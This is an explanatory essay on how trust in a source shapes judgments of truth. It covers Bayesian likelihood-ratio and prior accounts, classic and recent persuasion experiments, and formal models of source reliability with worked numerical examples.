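# How source credibility affects judgments of truth: evidence or prior belief?

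## What do credibility, evidence and prior belief mean?

People judge a statement partly by what it says and partly by who says it. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy a person considers a source, which may be a doctor, a newspaper, a neighbour or, more recently, an AI system. Psychologists have studied its effect on persuasion since the middle of the twentieth century. People have long observed that trusting a source makes someone more likely to judge its statements true, but researchers still disagree about how trust has this effect.

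In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) attributed the sentence "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium" to a man called Michael. They described Michael to some readers as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict. Suppose readers rate the sentence as truer when it comes from the nurse. They may treat the nurse's word as better evidence about coughs. Or they may expect a nurse to say something true before they have read the claim. Or they may believe the same thing about valium in both cases and just be more reluctant to tell a nurse that he is wrong.

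### Expertise and trustworthiness

The usual definition of credibility has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale set it out in 1953 in *Communication and Persuasion*. *The Demise of Trust*, by Crano and Riffat, restates expertise as the source's perceived capacity to produce valid information. Trustworthiness concerns whether the source wants to inform people or to win them over for its own gain. One part rarely makes up for a lack of the other. People tend to discount a source that profits from their agreement, however expert it is, as well as an honest person who knows nothing about the subject.

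Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, use the example of a carpenter to distinguish expertise from trustworthiness. She knows which wood suits which job and how to handle it. Expertise depends on the subject as well as the person, so she is no guide to neurosurgery. If she has surplus wood to sell, she has a reason to say it suits a job for which it is useless. That makes her less trustworthy, though her expertise hasn't changed. An honest friend with no experience of carpentry is trustworthy but lacks expertise, and may sincerely recommend the same useless wood.

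This definition fits political sources poorly. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) imagine a politician who has repeatedly defended policies of his own party that the listener knows were disastrous. If he is then asked about a party policy that succeeded, the listener will expect him to praise it, because it is his party's. But a listener who had concluded only that he gets things wrong should expect him to criticize it. The listener has learned which side he is on, and Young and de‐Wit argue that this kind of bias should be treated separately from expertise. Bias need not involve lying, since a partisan can believe everything he says and still favor his side because his information or reasoning is skewed towards it.

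Credibility, so defined, is a judgment made by the audience, so a charming quack can have much more of it than a competent but awkward specialist. Source reliability, in a formal model, is the probability that a source's reports track the truth, or the degree to which they do. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Madsen and colleagues note that some papers use "credibility" and others "reliability", and they use "reliability" throughout for ease of reading. The difference matters when discussing defences, because a campaign can raise a source's credibility without making the source more reliable.

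### Bayes' rule in odds form

"Evidence" and "prior belief" have exact meanings in probability theory. The prior belief is the probability a person gives a claim before taking the message into account, and the posterior belief is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood ratio to give the posterior. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the message is somebody's assertion, the ratio compares how likely this source would be to make it if the claim were true and if it were false.

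The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse at 7-to-5 to win, which has 7 chances in 12. A probability p becomes odds of p/(1 − p), and odds of q become a probability of q/(1 + q). Bayes' rule then needs one multiplication:

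posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose a reader gives a claim a prior probability of 0.30. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The reader thinks the source would make this claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 1.71. The posterior probability is therefore 1.71/2.71, or about 0.63, so the reader now thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

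If a source would say the same thing equally often whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1, so the odds do not change and belief stays at 0.30. Such a source is uninformative, but it can still be right. A carpenter who recommends her surplus wood for every job is right whenever that wood happens to suit, but her recommendation doesn't help the customer tell when it does.

If the first source's percentages were reversed, it would make the claim 20 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false. The ratio would be 0.25, the odds would fall to about 0.11, and belief would drop to about 0.10. Such a source is anti-reliable, meaning that its assertion of a claim is evidence against that claim. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says that one vehicle is better than another, which a wary buyer takes as a sign of the opposite.

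The strength of a claim as evidence depends only on the ratio of two probabilities: that the source would make the claim if it were true, and that it would make it if it were false. A source with probabilities of 8 and 2 per cent speaks less often than one with 80 and 20 per cent, but its claim is just as informative when it does speak.

Strong evidence for a claim can still leave it with a low posterior probability if its prior probability was very low. In *Bayesian Updating*, Orloff and Bloom (2014) use the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects about 1 person in 15,000. In their illustrative figures, 70 per cent of people with the disease have at least one of certain eye problems, compared with 7 per cent of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 10, which is strong evidence, but a person with such an eye problem still has less than one chance in a thousand of having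 the disease. Similarly, someone who still doubts a startling claim after hearing it from a trusted doctor may be giving the doctor's word a great deal of weight.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and Young and de‐Wit use the rule in this form:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 1 adds nothing to the sum, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The dispute about trust is hard to settle because we can see only the total in a person's final belief, and different parts can produce the same total. A reader who ends at 0.63 may have started at 0.30 and received a message with a ratio of 4. The reader may equally have moved from 0.30 to 0.63 on seeing who the source was, and then learned nothing from the message. Or trust may have raised the starting point to about 0.46, and a message with a ratio of 2 then raised it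 to 0.63.

### Three accounts of what trust changes

On the evidence account, trust changes the likelihood ratio. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) argues that the quality of an argument or test result and the source it comes from together determine a single ratio. The same advice about a medical treatment should therefore carry different weight coming from a doctor than from an anonymous blog. Listeners believe a claim more after hearing it from someone they consider truthful, and less after hearing it from someone they consider a liar.

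This makes it reasonable to consider the source when judging a claim. A patient, for example, can reasonably accept a doctor's recommendation without first reviewing the medical literature, because the doctor's word is evidence, and often the best the patient can get. Textbooks on argument have not always accepted this. Collins and colleagues recount that traditional lists of fallacies include both attacks on a speaker's character and appeals to authority, on the view that arguments should be judged on their content alone.

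In Hahn and colleagues' simple formal model, the reliability of the source and the truth of the claim are independent. Learning that the speaker is a nurse therefore gives no evidence about valium until the nurse makes a claim about it.

Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, also write that credibility works "through evidence evaluation rather than prior reliance alone". They assumed this in their model and did not test it against the alternative, and the word "alone" leaves some role for the prior. Their treatment of distrust is also inconsistent. In their equations, a statement from a non-credible source lowers belief in what it claims, which means a likelihood ratio below 1. In their simulation, a discredited source leaves belief unchanged, which means a ratio of 1. In the worked example,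 belief would fall from 0.30 to 0.10 in the first case and stay at 0.30 in the second, so a theory in which trust affects the likelihood ratio still has to specify how low the ratio can go.

On the prior account, trust in a source changes how probable a claim seemed to begin with. *Judging Truth*, by Brashier and Marsh, comes closest to providing a foundation for this account. They argue that people never meet a claim in complete ignorance. Most of what people hear in daily life is true, so they lean towards accepting the next thing they hear. One of their examples is the false report that Ghanaians must wear their wedding clothes to court to get divorced. A reader who knows nothing about Ghanaian law has only this general expectation to go on, and so leans towards believing the report. The argument could easily be extended to suppose that readers have different expectations for different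 sources, such as a high one for an encyclopedia and a low one for a gossip site.

Brashier and Marsh do not take that step themselves. They discuss base rates for claims in general, and treat knowledge about sources separately, as one of the things people retrieve from memory when they check a claim. The step also risks double counting. An encyclopedia's good record shows how its past assertions turned out, so a reader who uses that record to raise the prior, and then again to give weight to the assertion, has counted it twice.

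In clearer cases, the source shifts expectations by some route other than the assertion. A patient whose doctor telephones at nine in the evening, for example, suspects bad news before the doctor has said a word. The call has already changed the patient's prior belief, and the doctor's message will then have its own effect. The plausibility of the general lean towards "true" does not settle whether ordinary source effects are anything like this.

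The third possibility is that trust changes how readily a person answers "true" without changing what the person believes. A person who has to call a statement true or false needs an acceptance threshold, a level of apparent truth above which the answer is "true". A reader might give a claim a probability of 0.55 whether it comes from a doctor or a stranger. If the reader's threshold is 0.50 for the doctor and 0.60 for the stranger, the reader will answer "true" for the doctor and "false" for the stranger, despite believing the claim equally in both cases. Deference or politeness could produce this difference in thresholds.

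Allred and colleagues show the same separation in a simulation that did not involve sources. They attached extra value to correctly choosing the lowest point on a truth scale, which changed the simulated ratings but not the underlying judgment. To separate the two in real answers, researchers can use signal detection theory, which measures a person's general bias towards saying "true" separately from truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true statements from false ones. However, a bias towards "true" does not by itself establish the third account. Brashier and Marsh explain the general bias by base rates, which concern what people expect to be true.

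All three can happen at once, and the mixture matters for protecting people from false persuasion. Allred and colleagues list attacks on the credibility of truthful sources among the ways to mislead people, and "calibrated trust-building", meaning efforts to match trust to what a source deserves, among the defences. If trust works through the likelihood ratio, a justified warning about a source should weaken all its messages, including future ones. An overdone warning could push the ratio below 1, so that hearing a true claim from a health ministry makes people believe the claim less. Collins and colleagues suggest that political camps may polarise quickly if they come to respond to each other's claims in this way.

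If trust in a source works by changing people's prior beliefs, a defence against misinformation has to change what they expect before the message arrives, rather than weaken the message. If trust only lowers the threshold for calling a claim true, a campaign that makes people stricter will lead them to reject more true claims as well as more false ones. A survey that counted only the rejected falsehoods would make the campaign look successful, even if nobody had changed their mind about any of the claims.

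## How much does a credible source change what people judge true?

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports one of the first controlled measurements of the effect. Students in a history class at Yale read a booklet of four articles on disputed topics: whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the class had called trustworthy, while others saw the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1 per cent had called trustworthy.

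Hovland and Weiss wrote two versions of every article, with much the same facts but opposite conclusions. They attributed each version to a trusted source, such as Oppenheimer, for some students and to a distrusted one, such as *Pravda*, for others, so the arguments could not explain a difference between the sources. The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated national survey. Sixty-one students attended every session, which gave 244 readings, half of them attributed to a trusted source.

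When an article carried a trusted name, 23.0 per cent of readings moved the reader's opinion towards its conclusion, after subtracting those that moved it away. With a distrusted name, the figure was 6.6 per cent. The gap averaged 16.4 points, or about one reading in six, but varied widely by topic. It was 36 points on submarines, while on cinemas the distrusted source, a film-gossip columnist, was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Each topic had only 25 to 36 readings per source, so the differences between topics are much less certain than the average.

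The students learned the facts about as well from distrusted sources as from trusted ones. They answered 81.5 per cent of the quiz questions correctly for distrusted sources and 84.0 per cent for trusted ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. But they were more likely to think the facts justified an article's conclusion when they trusted its source. Among students who had already agreed with the article's position, 72 per cent thought the facts justified it when they trusted the source, and 51 per cent when they did not. Among the rest, the figures were 50 and 37 per cent. The source therefore affected this judgment about as much as the student's earlier opinion did.

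Hovland and Weiss noted that because every article was attributed to a source, their experiment could not show whether Oppenheimer had helped the case for submarines or *Pravda* had hurt it. They also noted that their students were a captive audience, whereas newspaper readers choose what to read and may never open a publication they distrust.

### The average effect on attitudes

When later experiments are included, the average effect is moderate. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, pooled 53 sets of data from 4,502 people, including the Yale students. They expressed each result as a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between the average attitudes of people who had the credible source and people who had the other one, divided by the spread of attitudes within the groups. Immediately after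 the message, d was 0.35 assuming that all the experiments measured one common effect, and 0.42 if the true effect could differ between experiments.

A d of 0.35 means that if we pick one reader at random from each group, the one who had the credible source will be more persuaded about 60 times in 100, assuming attitudes follow a bell curve. If the source made no difference, it would be 50 times in 100.

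Individual results ranged from −0.18 to 1.62, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. It covers only studies that measured attitudes more than once, because Kumkale and colleagues wanted to know how long the effect lasts (it had fallen to 0.21 or 0.23 by the second measurement). They also left out two reports in which participants had found the supposedly credible source no more credible than the other. The average therefore applies when people see a difference in credibility between two sources, and a campaign whose spokesman the public doesn't find credible should expect a smaller effect.

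A newer estimate, from 2026, pools 18 social media experiments with 14,188 participants and comes to 0.31 on nearly the same scale. This is close to the earlier average but measures something slightly different. It includes the effects of likes and other signs of popularity as well as sources, and it compares posts that have one of these cues with posts that have none. Hovland and Weiss compared a trusted name with a distrusted one, which should produce a wider gap. Within the newer set, authoritative sources had more effect than other sources, and students responded more strongly than other people, which matters here because so many of these experiments use students.

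These findings concern attitudes or impressions of credibility, which are not quite judgments that a statement is true. A reader can come to favour selling antihistamines freely without changing her mind about any fact. The Yale topics included both questions of opinion and questions of fact. Two of the factual questions were whether a submarine was practicable, which produced the largest gap between sources, and whether cinemas would close, which produced the only reversed gap. Sources therefore don't seem to have more or less influence on a question just because it is factual.

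### Ratings of single statements

In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) directly asked students in four experiments to rate the truth of statements from 1, "definitely false", to 6, "definitely true". The first two experiments used Norwegian students and statements about health, education and politics. For example, some students saw a statement about the size and age of the University of Oslo attributed to the university, some saw it attributed to a restorer called Ingvild Fosse, and some saw it with no source. The third and fourth experiments used German students and headlines in the style of Facebook posts, which came either from well-known news outlets or from invented ones with names like "KKN". Each statement appeared with different sources for different students, so differences between the statements could not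 explain the differences in the average ratings below.

| Experiment | Participants | Credible source | No source | Less credible source | Repeated statement | New statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expert or layperson) | 87 | 4.36 | 4.06 | 3.73 | – | – |
| 2 (expert or layperson) | 91 | 4.55 | 4.17 | 3.88 | 4.28 | 4.11 |
| 3 (real or invented outlet) | 64 | 3.90 | 3.49 | 3.43 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
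| 4 (real or invented outlet) | 80 | 3.61 | – | 3.33 | 3.91 | 3.37 |

The column without a source gives the baseline that the Yale experiment lacked. Compared with no source, an expert raised ratings by 0.30 and 0.38 points, and a layperson lowered them by 0.33 and 0.29. Among news outlets, only the credible ones affected ratings. Students rated the invented outlets 3.5 out of 9 for trustworthiness on average, and the real ones 7.0, but they rated headlines from invented outlets about the same as headlines with no outlet.

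The students may have rated the layperson's statement below an unlabelled one because they assumed the unlabelled one came from somebody better informed about universities than a restorer. In that case, her name only removed a favourable assumption, and the lower rating doesn't show that they took her word as evidence against the statement.

Students rated statements from an expert as truer than statements from a layperson by 0.63 points in the first experiment and 0.67 in the second, about an eighth of the scale. Even the layperson's statements averaged above the midpoint of 3.5, so the source mostly changed how true a statement seemed and did not turn a typical "false" into a "true". Nadarevic and colleagues call the effect strong, and by their statistics it is. But those statistics compare ratings from the same student, which removes the differences between people that affect the d of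 0.35 for attitudes, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

### Source and repetition

Nadarevic and colleagues also varied whether students had seen a statement before, because people tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. The usual explanation for this repetition effect is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest estimate of the effect of repetition, pooling 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the estimate is 0.37. That is about the size of the average source effect on attitudes, though again the designs differ. The experiments of Nadarevic and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because the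 same students judged the same statements. Source mattered more than repetition in the second and third experiments. In the fourth, repetition added 0.54 points, while using a real outlet instead of an invented one added 0.28. Students in that experiment rated a familiar headline from a dubious outlet higher than a new headline from a trustworthy one.

The fourth experiment also included headlines that contradicted something the students had just read. A student who had read that Turkey produces 70 per cent of the world's hazelnuts might later see the same headline with Italy in place of Turkey. Such headlines averaged 3.14, compared with 3.37 for new ones, and they scored lower even when attributed to a reputable outlet.

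In all three experiments that varied both source and repetition, the two effects were additive, meaning that a credible source raised ratings by about the same amount for familiar and new statements. Repetition could have mattered less for statements from experts if people had relied on the expert's word instead of a vague sense of familiarity. Each experiment had fewer than a hundred participants, enough to detect a moderate interaction between source and repetition but perhaps not a small one.

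Additive effects do little to settle what trust in a source changes, because several explanations predict them. The evidence account predicts them if ratings rise in step with log odds, since independent pieces of evidence add up in the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule. A source that raised the prior belief would also add a constant amount, as would one that made people readier to pick a high number on the scale.

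Sources can have a larger effect when experimenters tell participants that everything a particular speaker says is true, or that it is all false. In Ye, Attali and colleagues' *Supplementary Information to Systematic review and meta-Analysis of the Evidence*, the repetition effect was 0.64 for speakers marked as reliable, −0.21 for those marked as unreliable, and 0.43 when there was no such cue. The margin of error for the negative figure includes zero, and the estimates for marked speakers rest on only 16 results each. Still, the negative figure suggests that an explicit warning about a speaker can cancel the advantage that repetition gives a statement, which the unfamiliar names of invented news sites did not do.

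### Why news outlets sometimes make little difference

Experiments on news give less consistent results than experiments with single statements. In 2024, researchers reported five experiments on how people judge misleading headlines, including two that varied the outlet. In the larger of these two, with 10,541 participants, some people saw the headlines under the names of real American outlets and others saw them with no outlet named. The names raised the headlines' average reliability rating only from 3.35 to 3.57 (d = 0.15).

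The outlet's politics made some difference. Participants who were not political moderates rated misleading headlines 3.65 on average when the outlet shared their politics, 3.38 when it leaned the other way, and 3.40 when there was no outlet, so an opposing outlet barely lowered the ratings. But a conservative who trusts a real conservative newspaper may be relying on years of reading it as well as on its politics. The researchers therefore invented outlets for a further experiment and described each one to 790 American liberals and conservatives as left- or right-leaning and as high or low in credibility.

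The credibility description now had a very large effect. It raised ratings of misleading headlines from 2.43 to 3.94 (d = 1.55), and it also raised ratings of factual headlines. Shared politics added 0.75 points when the outlet had a good description, but only 0.23 when it had a bad one, which could be chance. These gains clearly differed, so partisans did not simply believe whatever their own side's outlets published. A bad reputation weakened the appeal of a politically friendly outlet, but may not have removed it.

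In other experiments, people use sources when experimenters vary them, but Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found that emphasising the publishers of news headlines did little to change how people judged those headlines. These findings may be compatible if readers of ordinary news can already infer from the headline most of what they would learn from the publisher's name.

Suppose an untrustworthy website publishes a hundred headlines, and ninety are so far-fetched that readers reject them without knowing the source. Naming the website can change opinions only about the other ten. Even if it lowers the rating of each of those by a full point, the average rating falls by just a tenth of a point. The name is good evidence, but readers don't need it to reject most of the headlines.

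This explanation requires that people can learn a good deal from headlines, and it seems they can. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news (d = 1.12), a difference around three times the average effect of a source on attitudes. Headlines in such experiments sometimes include the outlet's name, so their content may not explain the whole difference.

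The explanation also predicts that sources will matter again if researchers remove the usual link between an outlet and the plausibility of what it publishes. Nadarevic and colleagues did this by pretesting their headlines and keeping only those with average ratings between 3 and 4, which readers found neither plausible nor implausible. They then attributed the same headline to a real outlet for some students and an invented one for others, and sources had a clear effect. The experiment with invented American outlets also removed the link, but its participants were also told how credible each outlet was, which may account for much of its larger effect.

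In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants rated plausible and implausible claims about products, some labelled as advertisements and others as the results of brand testing. The plausibility of the claim mattered much more than the label, and the label affected ratings of plausible claims more than implausible ones. This only partly fits the explanation that a source matters more when it tells people something new. Calling a claim an advertisement gives people a new reason to doubt it if it had seemed reasonable, but tells them little if they already disbelieved it. By the same reasoning, a trustworthy source should help implausible claims the most, but it helped them less. Perhaps those claims were so unlikely that no ordinary source could make them believable.

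The evidence for this explanation is therefore good but indirect. A firmer test would use real headlines, measure how plausible each one seems without the outlet's name, and check whether adding the name mainly changes ratings of headlines whose plausibility doesn't match the outlet's reputation. If it does, outlet names could have almost no average effect in a news feed and still help readers recognize a plausible falsehood from a disreputable site, which is when they most need help.

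### Noticing the source

A source can only influence people who notice it. Nadarevic and colleagues suggest that this is why source mattered more than repetition in two of their experiments and less in the fourth. In the earlier experiments, some statements had no source, which may have drawn attention to the sources on the others. In the fourth, every headline had an outlet, as in an ordinary feed, and students may have paid less attention to it. This explanation came after the results, and no experiment in the series varied attention alone. The two experiments with American outlets differ in a similar way, since the effect was d = 0.15 with a name beside the headline and d = 1.55 with a full description of the outlet's credibility. If attention explains the difference, that is a reason to think credibility badges might work.

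People have more to distract them outside the laboratory. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* describes a field study in a university residence, where signs encouraged residents to take the stairs. It made no difference to stair use whether the signs cited a medical journal and a doctor or Facebook and a student. The residents may never have noticed the names, or they may have assumed that the housing office had approved every sign in the building, as it had approved these, and trusted them all equally. The study also measured behaviour, and people can believe that stairs are good for them and still take the lift. *How Effective Are Credible Sources in Changing Behavior?* (2026) therefore reviews effects on behaviour separately from effects on attitudes.

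### Knowledge and existing attitudes

How much a source's credibility matters depends heavily on what people already think and know. Kumkale and colleagues found the largest effect, 0.75, among people who had no attitude on the subject and knew little about it, such as those hearing about a fictitious product. The effect was 0.46 among people who had no attitude but knew a lot about the general area. Among people who probably already had an attitude, on a topic such as gun control or capital punishment, it was 0.33 for those with less knowledge and 0.24 for those with more, though the difference between these two figures could be due to chance.

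According to most theories of persuasion, people rely on the source when they are unable or unwilling to think about the arguments. The pooled results support this only for people without an existing attitude. People would be expected to think harder about topics that affect their own lives, but personal relevance had no clear effect on how much participants used the source. Among those with existing attitudes, the figure was 0.31 for topics of low relevance and 0.33 for topics of high relevance. Kumkale and colleagues had to infer from the topic whether participants held an attitude, and the experiments differed in many other ways, which weakens the comparison.

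Repeating a message also seemed to reduce the source effect among people without an attitude, from 0.78 to 0.53, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Nadarevic and colleagues found no such reduction, probably because their students saw a single sentence again, which made it more familiar but taught them nothing new. People who hear a whole argument several times have a chance to learn it and then judge it on its merits.

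People with firm views can show a smaller source effect even when they give the source as much weight as other people do. In the earlier worked example, a source with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the reader's belief by 33 points, from 30 to 63 per cent. The same source would raise the belief of someone already 95 per cent sure of the claim by less than 4 points, and that of someone 5 per cent sure by about 12. All three treat the source's word as equally strong evidence, but an experiment that measured only the change in their beliefs would find the largest effect in the reader whose initial view was least firm.

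## How can trust in a source count as evidence?

In the earlier example, the source had a likelihood ratio of 4 because the reader thought the source would make the claim 80 per cent of the time if the claim was true and 20 per cent of the time if it was false. Hardly anyone could give such percentages for a doctor or a newspaper. People have a rougher sense of how much they trust a source, and if trust works as evidence, there should be some way to convert that sense into a likelihood ratio.

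The philosophers of science Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modeled how much a positive reading supports a hypothesis when the instrument may be faulty. Psychologists have since applied their model to people, because a listener may not know whether a stranger is reliable, much as a scientist may not know whether an unfamiliar thermometer is.

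### From trust to a likelihood ratio

Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source is either completely reliable and always reports the truth, or completely unreliable and answers at random, as if by tossing a coin. The listener doesn't know which kind of source she has, so she assigns a probability, r, to the source being reliable.

Suppose r is 0.6 and the claim has a prior probability of 0.3. Imagine 1,000 such cases, with the source either asserting or denying the claim in each. The claim is true in 300 of them, and the source is reliable in 60 per cent of cases whether or not the claim is true.

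| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source | asserts it in 180 of 180 cases | asserts it in 0 of 420 cases |
| Unreliable source | asserts it in 60 of 120 cases | asserts it in 140 of 280 cases |
| All sources | asserts it in 240 of 300 cases | asserts it in 140 of 700 cases |

The source asserts a claim in 80 per cent of the cases where it is true and 20 per cent of those where it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Of 1,000 claims, 300 are true, and the source asserts 240 of these along with 140 of the 700 false ones. A listener who hears one of these 380 assertions should therefore give the claim a probability of 240/380, or about 0.63.

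The same steps work for any level of trust. If the claim is true, a reliable source always asserts it and an unreliable one does so half the time, which gives a probability of r + (1 − r)/2, or (1 + r)/2. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source asserts it, with probability (1 − r)/2. Dividing one by the other gives

likelihood ratio = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

The ratio is 1 when r is 0 (no trust), 3 when r is 0.5, 9 when r is 0.8 and 19 when r is 0.9, so a small increase in trust raises the ratio much more when the listener already trusts the source a great deal. The formula does not include the claim's prior probability, so two people who disagree about a vaccine but trust a doctor equally should give her word the same weight.

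Unreliable sources may also favour one answer. If an unreliable source asserts the claim with probability a, instead of half the time, the ratio becomes

likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

A salesman who praises nearly everything when he is unreliable might have an a of 0.9. If r, the probability that he is reliable, is still 0.6, his praise has a likelihood ratio of only 2.7, compared with 16 if a is 0.1. A witness who names a particular street is likewise more convincing than one who answers yes to a question, because someone guessing would probably have named a different street.

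Like Hahn and colleagues, Bovens and Hartmann assume that a source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true, so trust in the source doesn't affect the claim's prior probability. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend this assumption by arguing that the alternative would usually be odd. If vaccines caused autism, for example, that fact would have to affect the character of whoever was talking about it. They allow for exceptions, such as the claim that people in general suffer from confirmation bias, which, if true, would be a reason to trust the speaker less.

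No real doctor is always right or always guessing. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that Bovens and Hartmann's results cover only these two extremes. Merdes and colleagues reply, in effect, that the model describes what a listener knows about a source, not necessarily how the source reaches its answers. This seems fair for a single claim. A doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time gives the same ratio as a source with a 60 per cent chance of being perfect and a 40 per cent chance of guessing, and the difference between them begins to matter only with the second claim.

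### One report changes two beliefs

Only 180 of the 380 assertions in the table come from reliable sources, so after hearing the claim the listener should also lower her trust in the source, from 0.60 to about 0.47. A reliable source would assert the claim only if it was true, which she thought had a 30 per cent chance, whereas an unreliable source would assert it half the time.

Bayes' rule gives the change in trust directly. If h is the prior probability of the claim,

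posterior odds that the source is reliable = (h/a) × prior odds that it is reliable

Trust of 0.6 means odds of 1.5. Multiplying these odds by 0.3/0.5 gives 0.9, which lowers trust to 0.47. If the claim's prior had been 0.7 instead of 0.3, the odds would have risen to 2.1 and trust to 0.68. With a prior of 0.5, trust would have stayed at 0.6.

Now suppose the source makes a claim about another subject, and two listeners think its reliability carries over. For a listener who gave the first claim a prior of 0.3, the new claim has a ratio of about 2.8. For a listener who gave the first claim a prior of 0.7, the ratio is about 5.2. The source has almost twice the influence on the second listener, though neither has found out whether the first claim was true.

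A listener can come to believe an unlikely claim more while trusting its source less. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance on social media endorse the claim that vaccination causes autism. She should trust the acquaintance less, but if she previously thought him highly reliable, she should also take the claim more seriously. In the worked example, there is now a 47 per cent chance that the source is reliable, in which case the claim is certainly true, and a 53 per cent chance that it was guessing, in which case the claim still has its original probability of 0.3. The claim's new probability is therefore 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.3, or about 0.63.

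Evidence and prior belief are not entirely separate, because the prior for a claim affects how strongly the source's word will count next time, though not how strongly it counts for that claim. Merdes and colleagues call this way of revising trust expectation-based updating, and contrast it with judging a source by outcomes, as researchers do when they compare pregnancy test results with who turns out to be pregnant. Outcomes are a much better guide, but people often can't check them. Collins and colleagues found that people do revise their trust in a source according to how plausible its claim sounds.

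When a source loses trust by making a surprising claim, other sources can restore it. If a second, independent source with the same initial reliability makes the same unlikely claim, trust in the first source rises from 0.47 to 0.65, and a third raises it to 0.72. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found that people's own judgments of trust also fell and then recovered. Agreement should count for less if the sources share something that could make them all unreliable, such as training at the same poor medical school.

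A source that repeats itself is harder to handle. Suppose an unreliable source tosses a new coin for each assertion. If the same source asserts the original claim twice, belief should rise from 0.30 to 0.75. But a listener who updates her trust after the first assertion, and then gives the second a likelihood ratio of 2.8, will arrive at 0.83. That is too high because a reliable source's first assertion already settles the question, so its second adds nothing. The correct ratio for the second assertion is 1.75.

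To avoid this error, a listener would have to remember every report and recalculate from her original beliefs each time, which Merdes and colleagues think is unrealistic. Recalculating also gives implausible results under the all-or-nothing assumption. If a source says yes, then no, then yes to the same question, it cannot be perfectly reliable, so trust falls to zero and belief returns to the prior. A doctor who corrected one slip of the tongue would lose all her influence on that question.

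### Sources that mislead

In Bovens and Hartmann's basic model, the least reliable source answers at random, so a source's assertion can never be evidence against the claim it makes. Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed a model in which it can. *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson 2013) uses that model to simulate groups of people who exchange messages and change their trust in one another.

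Reliability in this model is the probability that a source asserts a claim if it is true, which Olsson and Angere assume is also the probability that it denies the claim if it is false. A source at 1 is always right, a source at 0.5 is guessing, and a source at 0 is always wrong. The listener doesn't know where the source falls, so she spreads her belief over the whole range. The average of that spread, t, determines the ratio:

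likelihood ratio = t/(1 − t)

An average of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4, and an average of 0.2 gives 0.25, which makes the source anti-reliable. An average of 0.5 means the source is guessing, so 0.6 gives a ratio of only 1.5. On Bovens and Hartmann's scale, trust of 0.6 gives a ratio of 4.

Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, set out the assumptions and derive general rules from them. A listener moves towards what a source says if t is above 0.5 and away from it if t is below 0.5. She trusts the source more after an expected message and less after a surprising one, whatever she thought of it before. If someone she distrusts says something she already doubts, she becomes surer that it is false and distrusts him more. The assumptions exclude a smoke alarm that never misses a fire but often goes off for toast, because it detects fires better than it detects their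 absence. They also exclude sources that speak up only when they have good news, because whether a source says anything must not depend on the truth.

The main practical advantage of the model is that a listener can be more or less sure how reliable a source is. If V is the variance of her spread of belief about its reliability, the update rule implies that

change in t = (2h − 1)V / [ht + (1 − h)(1 − t)]

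The change is proportional to V, so a surprising claim reduces trust in a familiar source less than in an unfamiliar one. Imagine that a listener starts out considering every level of reliability equally likely, then checks eight of a source's claims and finds seven correct. Her average estimate of its reliability is 0.8, so its next claim has a ratio of 4. Another listener with the same starting beliefs checks 98 claims and finds 79 correct, which gives the same average and ratio. The source then makes a claim with a prior of 0.3. For the listener who checked eight claims, the ratio for the claim after that drops to 3.6, while for the one who checked 98 it stays at almost 4. For Bovens and Hartmann's listener, who thinks the source must be either perfect or useless, it drops to 2.8.

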